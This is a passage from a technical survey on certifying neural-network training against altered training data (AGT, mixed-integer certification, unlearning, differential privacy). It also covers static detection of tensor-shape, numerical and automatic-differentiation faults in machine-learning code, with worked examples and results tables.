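2. The backward pass bounds each record's gradient.
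3. An aggregation rule combines these into an interval [Δ_L, Δ_U] for the average gradient, allowing for altered records.
4. The update moves both ends of each parameter's interval.

With step size γ, the last step is

θ_L ← θ_L − γ·Δ_U

θ_U ← θ_U − γ·Δ_L.

The lower end moves by the largest possible gradient and the upper end by the smallest, so the new interval covers every combination.

Take the network f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x), and suppose that earlier updates have left v in [0.9, 1.1] and w in [1.9, 2.1]. The next record is unaltered, with x = 1 and label y = 1, the loss is (f − y)² and the step size is 0.1. The hidden neuron lies in [1.9, 2.1] and the output in [1.71, 2.31], so the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, 2(f − y), lies in [1.42, 2.62]. Multiplying by the neuron's value puts the gradient for v in [2.70, 5.50]. The update then gives

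v in [0.9 − 0.55, 1.1 − 0.27] = [0.35, 0.83].

The gradient interval is exact here, but the new interval for v is three times as wide as the true range, which is about [0.53, 0.69]. A larger v has a larger gradient, so the update reduces it more, which brings the possible values closer together. Interval subtraction treats v and its gradient as independent, so it pairs the smallest v with the largest gradient.

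### How the limit on altered records enters the bound

AGT handles three kinds of change to the data. In each case, at most n records may differ, and b is the batch size.

- **Bounded change.** Up to n records may change, each within a set distance of its original features and label. The analysis computes how far each record's gradient could rise and adds the n largest rises to the sum.
- **Removal.** Up to n records may be missing. The average is highest when the missing records are those with the smallest gradients, so the upper bound is the average of the b − n largest.
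- **Replacement.** Up to n records may give way to entirely different ones. An arbitrary record could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training must first clip every entry of every record's gradient to the range [−κ, κ]. The upper bound then drops the n smallest gradients and counts κ for each of the n newcomers.

The lower bounds mirror these rules. For example, suppose that a batch has five records whose gradients for some parameter are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with n = 1 and κ = 5:

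| Permitted change to one record | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Its gradient moves by at most 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Removal | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Replacement by anything | 1 | 3.8 |

One replacement can move the average by at most 2κ/b, so its effect on an update halves when the batch size doubles.

Two simplifications make these rules fast but loose. The analysis picks the worst n records separately for each parameter, although a real alteration affects the same n records for all parameters. It also allows n altered records in every batch. The certificate is therefore valid for any dataset with up to n altered records in total, even if they all fall into one batch, but the analysis must also cover many datasets with more than n.

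The guarantees assume that altering the data does not change the initial parameters, the order of the records, or the training settings (such as step size and batch size). A certificate therefore covers one training run with one random seed. AGT does not detect whether a different shuffle of the same data would change a prediction.

### Why the box keeps growing

A single parameter shows what happens over many updates. Let θ start at 0, with loss (θ − y)²/2, step size 0.1 and a label y that may be anything in [0.9, 1.1]. The gradient is θ − y, so each update is

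θ ← θ − 0.1(θ − y).

After one update, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of θ, [0.09, 0.11]. After two, it gives [0.169, 0.211], which is wider than the true range. If the label y is the same in both updates, θ equals 0.19y and lies in [0.171, 0.209].

The difference looks harmless, but it compounds. If the interval for θ has width W, the interval for the gradient has width W + 0.2, and the next width is

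W + 0.1(W + 0.2) = 1.1W + 0.02.

After t updates, the computed width is 0.2(1.1ᵗ − 1). The true value of θ is y(1 − 0.9ᵗ), so the true width is 0.2(1 − 0.9ᵗ), which never exceeds 0.2.

| Updates | Computed width | True width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2,756 | 0.20 |

Training moves every possible θ towards its label, and the effect of the starting point disappears. The box containing these values can't shrink to match, because the update formula adds γ(Δ_U − Δ_L), which is never negative, to the width of each parameter's interval.

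In this example, we can avoid the growth by writing the update as 0.9θ + 0.1y, where θ occurs only once. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact range at every step. This rewriting works because the gradient is linear in θ. A network's gradient generally isn't linear in its parameters, and AGT analyses the update as written.

Guarantees are useful only for short training runs, because a smaller step size doesn't help if training then needs proportionally more updates. With 20 updates at a step size of 0.05, the computed width is 0.33, almost the same as the 0.32 for 10 updates at 0.1.

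### Certificates against altered training data

To certify a prediction, AGT runs the test input through the network with the final box as its parameters. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change to the training data could alter the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified.

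Sosnin, Müller and colleagues tested AGT on four tasks. They fine-tuned the last two models in the table, training only the dense layers and keeping the pre-trained convolutional layers fixed:

| Task | Model | Batch size | Passes over the data | Seconds per update, AGT | Seconds per update, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
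| Handwritten digits | Linear, 32 features | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Retinal scans | 2 convolutional layers, dense layer of 100 | 6,000 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Steering angles | Convolutional layers, dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 | 10,000 | 2 | 53 | 42 |

AGT roughly doubled the time per update on the electricity data and increased it by less than half on the digits and steering angles. On the retinal scans the overhead was nearly a factor of ten, although Sosnin and colleagues describe it as typically less than a factor of two.

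The electricity dataset has about two million records, so one pass takes about 200 updates. The bounds on the test error stayed informative even when every record could change slightly. The study also varied the training settings, with n = 100 and feature changes of up to 0.01. Larger batches tightened the bounds, because the same 100 altered records made up a smaller share of each batch. Wider and deeper networks loosened them. A larger step size made the network learn faster but loosened the bounds faster too, as in the one-parameter example.

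For the digits, only the labels could be wrong. Interval bounds on the usual multi-class loss are especially loose, so the researchers first compressed each image to 32 features without using the labels. Each batch was the whole training set, so three passes made only three updates. They compared AGT with two published methods. Randomized smoothing, which for this problem applies only to linear models, gave weaker guarantees than AGT when few labels could be wrong and stronger ones otherwise. Deep partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees than AGT in every case. It trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so one altered record can change only one vote. This took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for AGT.

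Partitioning is a more robust way to train a model, while AGT analyses a model trained in the ordinary way, except for the clipping that replacement requires.

In the retinal study, a network that separates normal from abnormal scans had not been trained on scans showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. The researchers fine-tuned it on batches of 3,000 drusen scans and 3,000 others, and assumed that the drusen data might be unreliable. A useful guarantee is that fine-tuning does not make the model less accurate. The proof held until about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, could be wrong. When the features could change instead of the labels, the proof failed at about 500 scans with changes of more than 0.02.

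The guarantees were much weaker when the test image could also change. With changes of up to 0.009 to test images, the certified accuracy was below 50% even when all the training data were clean. The low accuracy in that case comes from the network or the test-time bounds, since the parameters are known exactly.

For the steering model, Sosnin and colleagues let up to 300 labels per batch change slightly. Fine-tuning reduced the error on a video with difficult lighting, but the guaranteed limit on the error rose as more labels were allowed to change. How fast it rose depended strongly on the size of each change.

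### Removing a person's data

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR can give people the right to have their data deleted. A model trained on that data may then need retraining. The SISA method reduces the time this takes by dividing the data among several models, so that only the affected model goes offline for retraining.

AGT could let that model keep making predictions in the meantime. If a prediction provably stays the same after the removal of any n records, it matches the retrained model's prediction, provided there have been at most n deletion requests and retraining uses the same initial parameters and data order. The guarantee covers only the prediction, and the model's stored parameters still depend on the deleted records until it is retrained.

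Removal is the easiest change to certify because it adds no unknown data. The bound therefore uses only gradients of records that were in the batch, and training does not require gradient clipping. Sosnin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 3,000 artificial points in two interlocking half-moons and mapped where they could certify its predictions. For the same n, the uncertified region around the decision boundary was smallest for removal and largest for replacement.

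### Adding less noise to private predictions

Differential privacy limits what an answer can reveal about any one person's record. A randomised answer is ε-differentially private if replacing one record changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e^ε. The usual method is to add random noise in proportion to how much one record could change the answer.

For a yes-or-no prediction coded as 1 or 0, one record could change the answer by 1 in the worst case over all datasets. Adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough to hide this change, and the reported answer is "yes" if the noisy value is above 0.5. At ε = 1, the noise flips the answer about 30% of the time, even if the prediction hardly depends on any single record.

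AGT can prove that a particular prediction is more stable than the worst case. Wicker and colleagues combine it with a 2007 theorem by Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith about *smooth sensitivity*, which weighs how far a dataset is from one where a single record matters. If no n′ replacements can change the prediction, noise from a Cauchy distribution with scale

(6/ε)·exp(−εn′/6)

gives the same ε guarantee. For ε = 1 and n′ = 50, the scale is about 0.0014 and the noise flips the answer less than 0.1% of the time. Near the decision boundary, where n′ = 0, the scale is 6, much worse than the Laplace noise. The Cauchy scale becomes the smaller of the two only when n′ exceeds about 10.8/ε, so stronger privacy requires certificates for more replacements.

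Wicker and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, retinal scans and film reviews. For the reviews, GPT-2, an early language model, turned each of 40,000 texts into 768 numbers, and a network with 100 hidden neurons learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It reached almost 80% accuracy, and Wicker and colleagues could certify some predictions against the addition or removal of up to 50 reviews. A training run took 55 seconds with AGT and 25 without. Across the three tasks, accuracy stayed close to the noise-free model's at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard noise allowed.

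The training runs were again short. The settings Sosnin and colleagues list for the film reviews amount to three updates on the whole dataset. The certificates weakened as training continued, so stopping early gave stronger privacy. Clipping gradients more tightly also increased the share of certified predictions but made the retinal model less accurate.

The theorem requires that the noise scale change by a factor of at most exp(ε/6) when one record changes, because the scale depends on the data and could itself leak information. Interval bounds computed for every n up to some limit meet this condition, because one altered record can lower the certified number n′ by at most 1. Wicker and colleagues suggest computing certificates for fewer than ten values of n to save time, but this can break the condition. With only n = 10 and n = 50, changing one record could reduce n′ from 50 to 10 and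 multiply the noise scale by exp(40ε/6).

*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the approach to predictions that can be any real number. The worst-case change over all datasets may then be infinite, so the standard noise is undefined. AGT still gives a finite limit on the change. If the output lies in [l, u] for up to k altered records and in [l′, u′] for up to k + 1, altering one more record can move it by at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

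They also used AGT to make the trained parameters themselves private, so that the model can be published. Their algorithm, Abstract Gradient Sampling, adds noise to the parameters at chosen points during training. The noise hides the influence of the data used up to that point, so the box can shrink to a single point before training continues. This removes the accumulated width that limits ordinary AGT, but each release of noisy parameters uses up part of the privacy budget.

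For small ε, the algorithm clearly outperformed DP-SGD, the standard method, which adds noise at every update. The comparison used digits and film reviews, with the same batch size and step size for both methods. But the algorithm applies to fewer kinds of model. For a model with p parameters, the ε/6 in the smoothness condition becomes ε/(6p). When p is large, datasets that differ in many records get almost as much weight as those that differ in a few, and the noise approaches the worst case.

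### Analysing all the updates together

The box loses track of how parameters depend on each other and on the data. Sosnin and colleagues measured this loss by writing training as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both continuous and whole-number variables. They used 128 half-moon points, a model with ten parameters and 14 updates, and allowed one wrong label. The table gives the sum of the ten interval widths:

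| Method | Updates analysed together | Total width | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Mixed-integer | 1 | 198.5 | 290 |
| Mixed-integer | 3 | 79.0 | 54,192 |
| Mixed-integer | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| Mixed-integer | 7 | 65.1 | 67,847 |
| Mixed-integer | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 |

Solving each update separately narrowed the bounds by only 42%, while solving all 14 together made them 22 times narrower than plain intervals. Most of the looseness therefore came from information that the box did not carry from one update to the next. Each problem had a one-hour limit, which probably explains why seven updates gave a wider result than five.

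With only 128 labels to flip, the researchers could also retrain the model for every case. Each end of each parameter's interval matched a value that some flip produced. The certified region was still slightly too small, because predictions on test points used the final box, in which the ten parameters vary independently.

### Exact certification

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, closed this last gap in February 2026 by putting the test predictions into the same problem. The program contains:

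- a variable for each record's features and label, and a 0-or-1 variable that marks whether the record has changed, with at most n marks in total
- the equations of the forward pass, backward pass and parameter update for every batch, with a 0-or-1 variable for whether each ReLU is active
- the final model's prediction for each test point, and the number of wrong predictions as the quantity to maximise.

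In the one-parameter example, this means keeping θ₁ = 0.1y and θ₂ = 0.9θ₁ + 0.1y as equations with the same y. The largest possible θ₂ is then exactly 0.209.

The method is complete because these equations describe the training run without approximation. The solver uses branch and bound, tracking the most test errors caused by any dataset found so far and an upper bound for all permitted datasets. When the two are equal, they give the exact worst case. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a sound certificate, though it may not be tight.

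All the published experiments use linear models, although the equations also cover ReLU networks. The classification datasets were Iris, with 80 training records, and Halfmoons, with 100 points, and the regression dataset had 320 records of diabetes patients. Each run had one hour and eight processor threads. On Halfmoons, the solver proved the exact worst case only when fewer than six labels could be wrong. For six or more, it returned a certificate but did not prove that the certificate was the best possible.

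The size of the mixed-integer program explains these limits. A ReLU network needs a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron, for each record in a batch, at each update. The electricity network, with 50 neurons, batches of 10,000 and about 200 updates, needs about 100 million of these variables, and solving time can grow exponentially with their number.

Sosnin and colleagues made the problem easier by tightening the ranges of its variables in advance. For example, when records can be replaced by anything, their method keeps the original records with their narrow ranges and adds n separate unknown records that may take their places, so only the unknown records need wide ranges. On Iris with up to eight replacements, this made the certified limit improve faster.

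### Other certificates for training

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz developed two closely related methods. *FullCert* (2024) was the first to compute sound, deterministic bounds for joint changes to the training data and the test input. It comes with an open-source library, BoundFlow, and a theoretical analysis of when the bounds converge during training. Their later method, MIBP-Cert (first called BiCert), replaces interval arithmetic with a mixed-integer program for each update.

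Sosnin and colleagues describe the differences as follows:

| Method | Permitted changes | What it analyses at once | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | Bounded changes to all records | One update, with intervals | No |
| MIBP-Cert | Bounded changes to all records | One update, with a mixed-integer program | No |
| AGT with intervals | Changes to, or removal or replacement of, up to n records | One update, with intervals | No |
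| Exact method | Changes to or replacement of up to n records | All updates and the test predictions | Yes |

In the half-moon experiment, solving one update at a time gave bounds 13 times wider than solving the whole run at once. This suggests how much precision MIBP-Cert could lose between updates, since it takes a similar update-by-update approach.

On the small datasets of the 2026 study, the incomplete methods gave a certified accuracy of 0%. With 80 or 100 training records, each altered record makes up a large share of a batch, so the box soon becomes too wide to certify anything. AGT's useful results came from batches of thousands of records, far more than the exact method can handle.

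## Finding faults in differentiable code before it runs

A certificate for a training run assumes that the training code does what its author meant, but the code often doesn't. A matrix with the wrong number of columns stops the run. A logarithm of zero can fill the model with meaningless values, sometimes after days of computation. If an AD tool leaves a term out of a gradient, the error may go unnoticed because training continues and produces a worse model.

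Many of these faults involve tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of deep learning bugs in which wrong tensor shapes are among the most frequent faults and often cause crashes. The same literature lists unintended type conversions, wrong padding, wrong masks and models left in training mode when they should be in evaluation mode.

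### Matrices that don't fit together

A tensor's shape is the list of its sizes along each dimension. Suppose a network for handwritten digits takes a batch of B images with 784 pixels each, as a tensor of shape B × 784. The first layer multiplies this by a 784 × 120 matrix, giving a B × 120 result. The second layer mistakenly has an 80 × 10 matrix, which can't multiply that result because 120 and 80 don't match, but PyTorch reports the error only when it runs that line.

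PyTea, the tool that Jhoo, Park and colleagues (2021), in *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors*, presented, finds such faults in the source code. It reduces each PyTorch operation to its effect on shapes, follows the possible paths through the program and uses symbols for unknown sizes. Each operation adds a constraint:

| Operation | Resulting shape | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a × b by c × d | a × d | b = c |
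| Reshape a × b to c × d | c × d | a·b = c·d |
| Read an image file | k × h × w | k is between 1 and 4 |

The constraint solver Z3 then looks for sizes that the program's inputs and branch conditions allow but that violate an operation's requirement. If it finds some, PyTea reports the line responsible. If it proves that there are none, the path is free of shape errors. If Z3 can't do either, PyTea returns "don't know".

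For example, a program might read a 28 × 28 image and reshape it to 784 numbers. The constraint is k·784 = 784, where k is the number of colour channels. It holds for a grey image (k = 1) but fails for an ordinary colour image (k = 3), so testing on grey images would not reveal the fault. PyTea found the reverse problem in one of PyTorch's official example projects, which crashed on grey images because it required three channels.

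Loops with a fixed number of passes are easy to unroll. For a loop over a dataset of unknown size, PyTea checks only two cases, an ordinary batch and a smaller final one. With 60,000 images in batches of 64, the last batch has 32, and a network that requires 64 crashes on it.

Branches inside a network are harder to analyze because each one can double the number of paths. If each of 24 blocks can randomly skip a layer, there are 2²⁴ paths, almost 17 million. PyTea keeps only one side of a branch if both sides return the same shape, neither changes anything outside the block, and the constraints don't depend on the branch condition.

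Jhoo and colleagues tested PyTea on the 11 projects in PyTorch's official examples. It analysed six without changes and three more after the researchers bypassed a complicated data-loading stage. It failed on the other two, which used unsupported libraries. Each successful analysis took less than 2.5 seconds, and PyTea found the errors that the researchers had planted. It also found the fault in all six programs collected from the question site StackOverflow. An earlier analyser by Hattori and colleagues handled three of the 11 projects, all with modifications, and none of the six StackOverflow programs.

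These are small samples, and every planted error was a target tensor one row too short. PyTea produced no false alarms in the tests, but Jhoo and colleagues describe it as a bug-finder rather than a verifier. It can miss errors when a shape depends on the values in a tensor. For example, selecting a tensor's entries with a boolean mask gives a result whose length is the number of true entries in the mask, which PyTea doesn't track.

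*Tensors Fitting Perfectly* (2021) takes a more gradual approach, letting programmers annotate as many or as few shapes as they like. Its tool infers what it can about the rest, checks the result with a constraint solver and allows run-time checks alongside the static ones. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, is stricter and makes the shape part of a tensor's type, so a program with mismatched shapes doesn't compile.

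A program can also have the wrong shapes without violating any constraint. When two tensors differ in shape, PyTorch often expands them to match, which is called broadcasting. If 64 predictions have shape 64 × 1 and their labels have shape 64, subtracting them gives a 64 × 64 table of every prediction minus every label. The mean of the squares is still a single number, so training runs without an error. But that loss is smallest when every prediction equals the average label, so the model learns to ignore its input. A checker that tests only whether each operation can run will accept this program. Finding the fault requires the programmer to state the intended shape.

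### Logarithms of zero and other numerical faults

Shapes say nothing about the numbers inside a tensor. For these, an analyser can propagate intervals through the network's computation graph and compare each operation's input range with the values that would make it fail. *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures*, by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2020), was the first work to do this before training, when the parameters are still unknown. Their tool, DEBAR, raises an alarm in cases such as these:

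| Operation | DEBAR raises an alarm if x can be |
|---|---|
| eˣ | so large that the result overflows (above about 88.7 in 32-bit arithmetic) |
| log x | zero or negative |
| y/x | zero |
| √x | negative |

A typical fault occurs in classifiers that apply softmax and then a logarithm. Softmax turns a list of scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities by dividing each exponential e^sᵢ by the sum of all the exponentials. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) work through a real program with two inputs and two scores in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*. Each score is the sum of two products and a bias, so if all inputs, weights and biases lie in [−10, 10], each score lies in [−210, 210].

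Softmax never returns 0 in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit floating point. If the scores are 210 and −210, the smaller probability is about e⁻⁴²⁰, or 10⁻¹⁸², which is far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds the probability to 0, and the logarithm fails. The analysis therefore includes 0 in the interval for the probabilities, [0, 1], and flags the logarithm.

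Plain intervals would raise many false alarms here, for the same reason that they give loose derivative bounds. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a program that builds rectangles from a centre c and an offset r, then divides by the area. If c lies in [−1, 1] and r in [1, 2], the left edge c − r lies in [−3, 0] and the right edge c + r in [0, 3], so interval subtraction puts the width in [0, 6]. If the height has the same range, the analysis can't rule out an area of 0. But the width is (c + r) − (c − r) = 2r, which is at least 2. DEBAR keeps such linear equations between quantities, which avoids this alarm.

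A network may have millions of parameters, and tracking a separate interval for each would take too long. DEBAR starts with a single interval for a whole tensor and splits it only where the program treats parts of the tensor differently. When the researchers gave every entry its own interval, the analysis took more than 30 minutes for each of 33 of the 57 networks. With DEBAR's grouping, every network took less than three minutes.

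DEBAR found all the known faults in nine small networks without a false alarm. On 48 larger networks from TensorFlow's research repository, it raised 529 alarms, of which 230 (43%) were false. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 93%, but this figure also counts the many operations that DEBAR correctly did not flag. The most common cause of false alarms was an operation that selects entries by an index unknown in advance, because DEBAR had to merge the ranges of all the entries that could be selected.

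The 299 correct alarms also come from fewer separate mistakes, because one missing normalisation can trigger alarms at many later operations. A single network accounts for 202 of the alarms. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues count 11 faulty statements in the source code, three of which the developers had repaired.

Li and colleagues built RANUM, which extends DEBAR to PyTorch programs that build their graph while running. They tested both tools on a benchmark of 63 programs with 79 known defects from Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021). RANUM found all 79 defects and DEBAR found 48. All the defects DEBAR missed were in PyTorch programs it couldn't handle, so the difference comes from wider language support, not tighter ranges. These detection rates don't measure false alarms.

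RANUM can also show that an alarm is real. In the softmax example, it finds weights and inputs that give scores of 100.9 and −100.9, which are far enough apart for a probability to round to 0. It then constructs a training example that would lead to those weights after one update. This succeeded in 93% of runs. A real defect may still not matter in practice. Li and colleagues examined 53 of the defects in their original projects and judged that 13 needed no repair, for example because the divisor was a random number that would almost never be close to zero.

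Later work has moved towards testing. In *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for each of 61 unstable library functions to predict whether raising or lowering the function's inputs would cause a failure. Their tool runs a program repeatedly, using AD to pass these predictions back to the program's inputs and adjust them. It found all 79 benchmark defects and 13 new defects in 15 applications from GitHub. Developers had confirmed one of the new defects.

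Some of these faults produce a wrong number instead of an error. To avoid dividing by zero, PyTorch's cosine similarity replaces any vector length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸. In one of Sharmin and colleagues' examples, a vector has length 9.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the function returns 0.84 instead of 0.91. In another program, a numerical fault made a brain-scan classifier report "no tumor" when it should have reported a tumor. DEBAR covers only eight operations and checks for invalid inputs, so it would not detect a plausible but inaccurate result. Testing can detect such a result by comparing it with the output of a more accurate implementation, but it can't prove that a program has no such faults.

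### Valid values with invalid gradients

Training also computes derivatives, which can fail even where the function's values are valid. DEBAR accepts the square root of 0 because the result is 0, but the derivative of √x, 1/(2√x), is infinite at 0. For √(x·0), AD multiplies this infinity by the derivative of the inner expression, which is 0, and returns "not a number". The same happens with the distance between two points on a line, √((p − q)²), when p = q. The next update spreads the "not a number" value to the parameters.

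Li and colleagues check only the forward computation for failures, on the grounds that any input that makes a gradient invalid also causes a failure there. The square root is a counterexample, because it is defined at 0 but its derivative is not. An analyser can catch this fault by applying the same interval check to the code that AD generates. For x in [0, 1], the derivative code divides by 2√x, whose range [0, 2] contains 0, so the check reports a possible division by zero.

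*Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a symbolic command that returns a derivative together with the exact condition on the inputs under which it is valid. For log(3/x), it returns the derivative −1/x and the condition x ≠ 0. It collects these conditions from the calculus theorems it applies, such as the quotient rule, which requires a nonzero denominator. The command differentiated all 500 randomly generated test functions, but it handles only functions of one variable.

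Programmers usually prevent divisions by zero by moving the denominator slightly away from it, and this can make the gradient much worse. Johnson, Maxfield and colleagues (2023), in *Software-based Automatic Differentiation is Flawed*, study the function (x² − 4)/(x − 2), which simplifies to x + 2 and so has slope 1. As written, it is 0/0 at x = 2. Adding a small ε to the denominator there gives 0/ε = 0, where the correct value is 4. The quotient rule gives the derivative

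2x/ε − (x² − 4)/ε² = 4/ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁸, the slope is 400 million instead of 1. A smaller ε makes the error larger, but programmers usually choose ε as small as they can. The repaired program no longer divides by zero, so a check for division by zero does not detect the error.

RANUM repairs a logarithm by clipping its argument, replacing any value below, say, 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶. Below that limit the result is constant, so its derivative is 0 and training can't correct the parameters that made the argument too small. Li and colleagues found two cases where the developers' own repair, adding 10⁻⁶ to the argument, was better for this reason. They rated RANUM's repairs as equal to or better than the developers' in 37 of the 40 cases that needed a repair.

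### Which variables need a derivative

An AD tool needs to compute derivatives only for a program's active variables, which both depend on the chosen input and affect the chosen output. Activity analysis identifies these variables. The following program extends an example in *Knowledge-Based Automatic Generation of Linear Algebra Algorithms and Code* (2014). We want the derivative of z with respect to v.

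| Statement | Depends on v? | Affects z? | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| a := 3v | yes | yes | a′ = 3 |
| x := v² | yes | yes | x′ = 2v |
| w := sin(x) | yes | no | not needed |
| c := 2y | no | yes | zero |
| z := a·x + c | yes | yes | z′ = a′·x + a·x′ |

At v = 2, a is 6 and x is 4, so z′ = 3·4 + 6·4 = 36. This is correct because the derivative of z = 3v³ + 2y is 9v². The tool skipped two lines and one term of the last derivative.

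If the analysis wrongly decides that a doesn't depend on v, the tool sets a′ to 0 and returns 6·4 = 24. The value of z is still right, and no error message appears. Differentiating a variable unnecessarily, such as w, only wastes time and memory. A safe analysis must therefore treat a variable as active whenever it might be.

Loops make this analysis harder because a dependence can take several passes to appear. If a loop repeats "b := a; a := v", a single pass marks a, but not b, as dependent on v. The analysis has to repeat until it marks no new variables. *CuAD* (Joo, 2026), a tool for programs on graphics processors, works this way. It follows dependence only forward from the inputs, so it would also differentiate w in the earlier example.

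Reused memory is a common source of wrong answers. The documentation of Enzyme.jl, the Julia interface to the Enzyme AD compiler, gives a function that computes x⁵ by repeatedly multiplying a temporary array entry by x. At x = 1.2, the derivative is 5·1.2⁴ = 10.368. If the user labels the temporary array as constant, Enzyme has nowhere to store its derivative, and an older version of the documentation warns that the result is 0.0. Later guidance, quoted in the Julia forum thread *Error using Enzyme to autodiff wrt Flux neural net parameters*, says that Enzyme raises an error when it detects such a case. Rust's *DiffActivity* page describes a similar label in the Rust compiler's AD feature.

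The compiler's own analysis can also be wrong. In February 2024, a user reported that an update to Enzyme's activity analysis produced an incorrect derivative.

Overwriting an input causes a related error. Suppose a program replaces x by x², starting from x = 3. The derivative is 2·3 = 6, but if the backward run reads x after it has been overwritten, it computes 2·9 = 18. CuAD saves memory by rereading inputs during the backward run, so it assumes that a program never overwrites the arrays it reads. Programmers must split any program that does. CuAD also reports code that it can't differentiate, because a plausible but wrong derivative does more harm than an error message.

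### Pitfalls of automatic differentiation

Even an AD tool without bugs can return a derivative that its user doesn't want. Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*, sort these surprises into four categories. They don't discuss static analysis, but the checks above would catch some of them:

| Category | Example | What a static check could do |
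|---|---|---|
| The function itself has an unhelpful derivative | The average of cos(ωt) over a long time | Nothing, since code and derivative are both correct |
| The code approximates the function | A sine taken from a table of stored values | Warn that the input reaches the output only through a table index |
| One branch has a misleading derivative | A shortcut for x = 0 | Reject conditions that contain active variables |
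| Rounding errors grow in the derivative | log(eˣ − 1) for small x | Flag a possible logarithm of 0, but not a gradual loss of accuracy |

The average of cos(ωt) from time 0 to T is sin(ωT)/(ωT), which tends to 0 as T grows. At ω = 1, however, the derivative of this average with respect to ω keeps swinging between about −1 and 1. An optimiser that follows this derivative moves in an essentially arbitrary direction, even though the code contains no fault that an analyser could find.

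Approximations can produce wrong derivatives because AD differentiates the code, not the formula behind it. A table of sines is constant between its entries, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere. Iterative methods such as Heron's, which finds √a by improving a guess until the error is small enough, can fail in a similar way. If the first guess for √4 is already 2, a loop that checks the error first stops immediately. The result then doesn't depend on a, and AD returns a derivative of 0 instead of 1/4. A tool could at least warn about this, because the loop's stopping condition contains a.

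The shortcut "if x = 0 then return 0, else return x" gives a wrong derivative at the single point x = 0. Hückelheim and colleagues point out that such points are not rare in practice. Libraries for matrix arithmetic often include shortcuts for factors of 0 and 1 because those values are common.

*Differentiable Scripting* (2021) describes a language that forbids branching on active variables. Active variable names start with a lowercase letter and passive ones with an uppercase letter, so the compiler can detect violations in a single pass over the program. This rule catches the shortcut, but it also rejects ReLU written as a branch.

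A check of the source code can still miss a branch that the compiler changes later. Hückelheim and colleagues give a version of the shortcut that returns sin(x) when x = 0. Its derivative there is cos(0) = 1, which is correct. But because sin(0) = 0, a compiler may replace sin(x) in that branch with the constant 0, which makes the derivative 0. Enzyme differentiates code after the compiler has optimised it, so it can encounter such changes.

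The error in log(eˣ − 1) comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers when x is near 0. At x = 10⁻¹⁰, 64-bit arithmetic gives the value −23.03 with an error of less than 10⁻⁷, but the derivative eˣ/(eˣ − 1), which is about 10 billion, has an error of about 800. Johnson and colleagues' function has the same weakness. When x is within about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 2 but doesn't round to 2, rounding removes the small term that distinguishes x² from its tangent line, and PyTorch and TensorFlow return a slope of 2 instead of 1. Interval checks for invalid operations don't detect these errors. To detect them, an analysis would have to bound the rounding error of the derivative code itself.

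Tests can catch some of the faults that static checks miss, if they compare AD with an independent calculation. The common dot-product test compares forward mode with reverse mode, and Joo reports that all of CuAD's derivatives pass it to within rounding error. But if both modes rely on the same faulty activity analysis, they can pass the test with the same wrong answer. In the five-line program, both would return 24. A finite difference avoids this problem because it uses only the program's values. Raising v from 2 to 2.001 raises z by about 0.03602, which gives a slope of 36.02 and exposes the missing term.

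## Proving the differentiator and the verifier correct

Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), is an S-shaped activation function with derivative 1/(1 + |x|)². The derivative is positive everywhere, so the function never falls as x rises, but its computed value sometimes does fall in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 16,777,216, the computer rounds 1 + x down to x and returns exactly 1. At x = 16,777,218, it rounds 1 + x up to 16,777,220 and returns about 0.99999988. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses softsign to show that code can lack a property that its formula has.

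A correct proof about a network can therefore not apply to the network that runs. A verifier's result can also be wrong for that network if the verifier was given a different model or has a bug. Even published methods can have bugs, as the two unsound continuity analyses of 2010 and 2012 did.

### The exported model

Before most verifiers can check a PyTorch network, an exporter must convert it to an exchange format such as ONNX. George and colleagues describe how this conversion can change what the network computes. Some exporters run the network on one example and record the operations it performs. If the program is "if x > 0 then 2x else −x" and the example is x = 1, the exporter records only 2x. A verifier would then correctly prove that 2x increases throughout [−1, 1], but the original program's output decreases from x = −1 to x = 0.

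The file may also leave out details that affect the result. Exchange formats hide number formats and numerical optimisations, and the meaning of an ONNX operation depends on the file's operator set version.

### Rounding errors and false certificates

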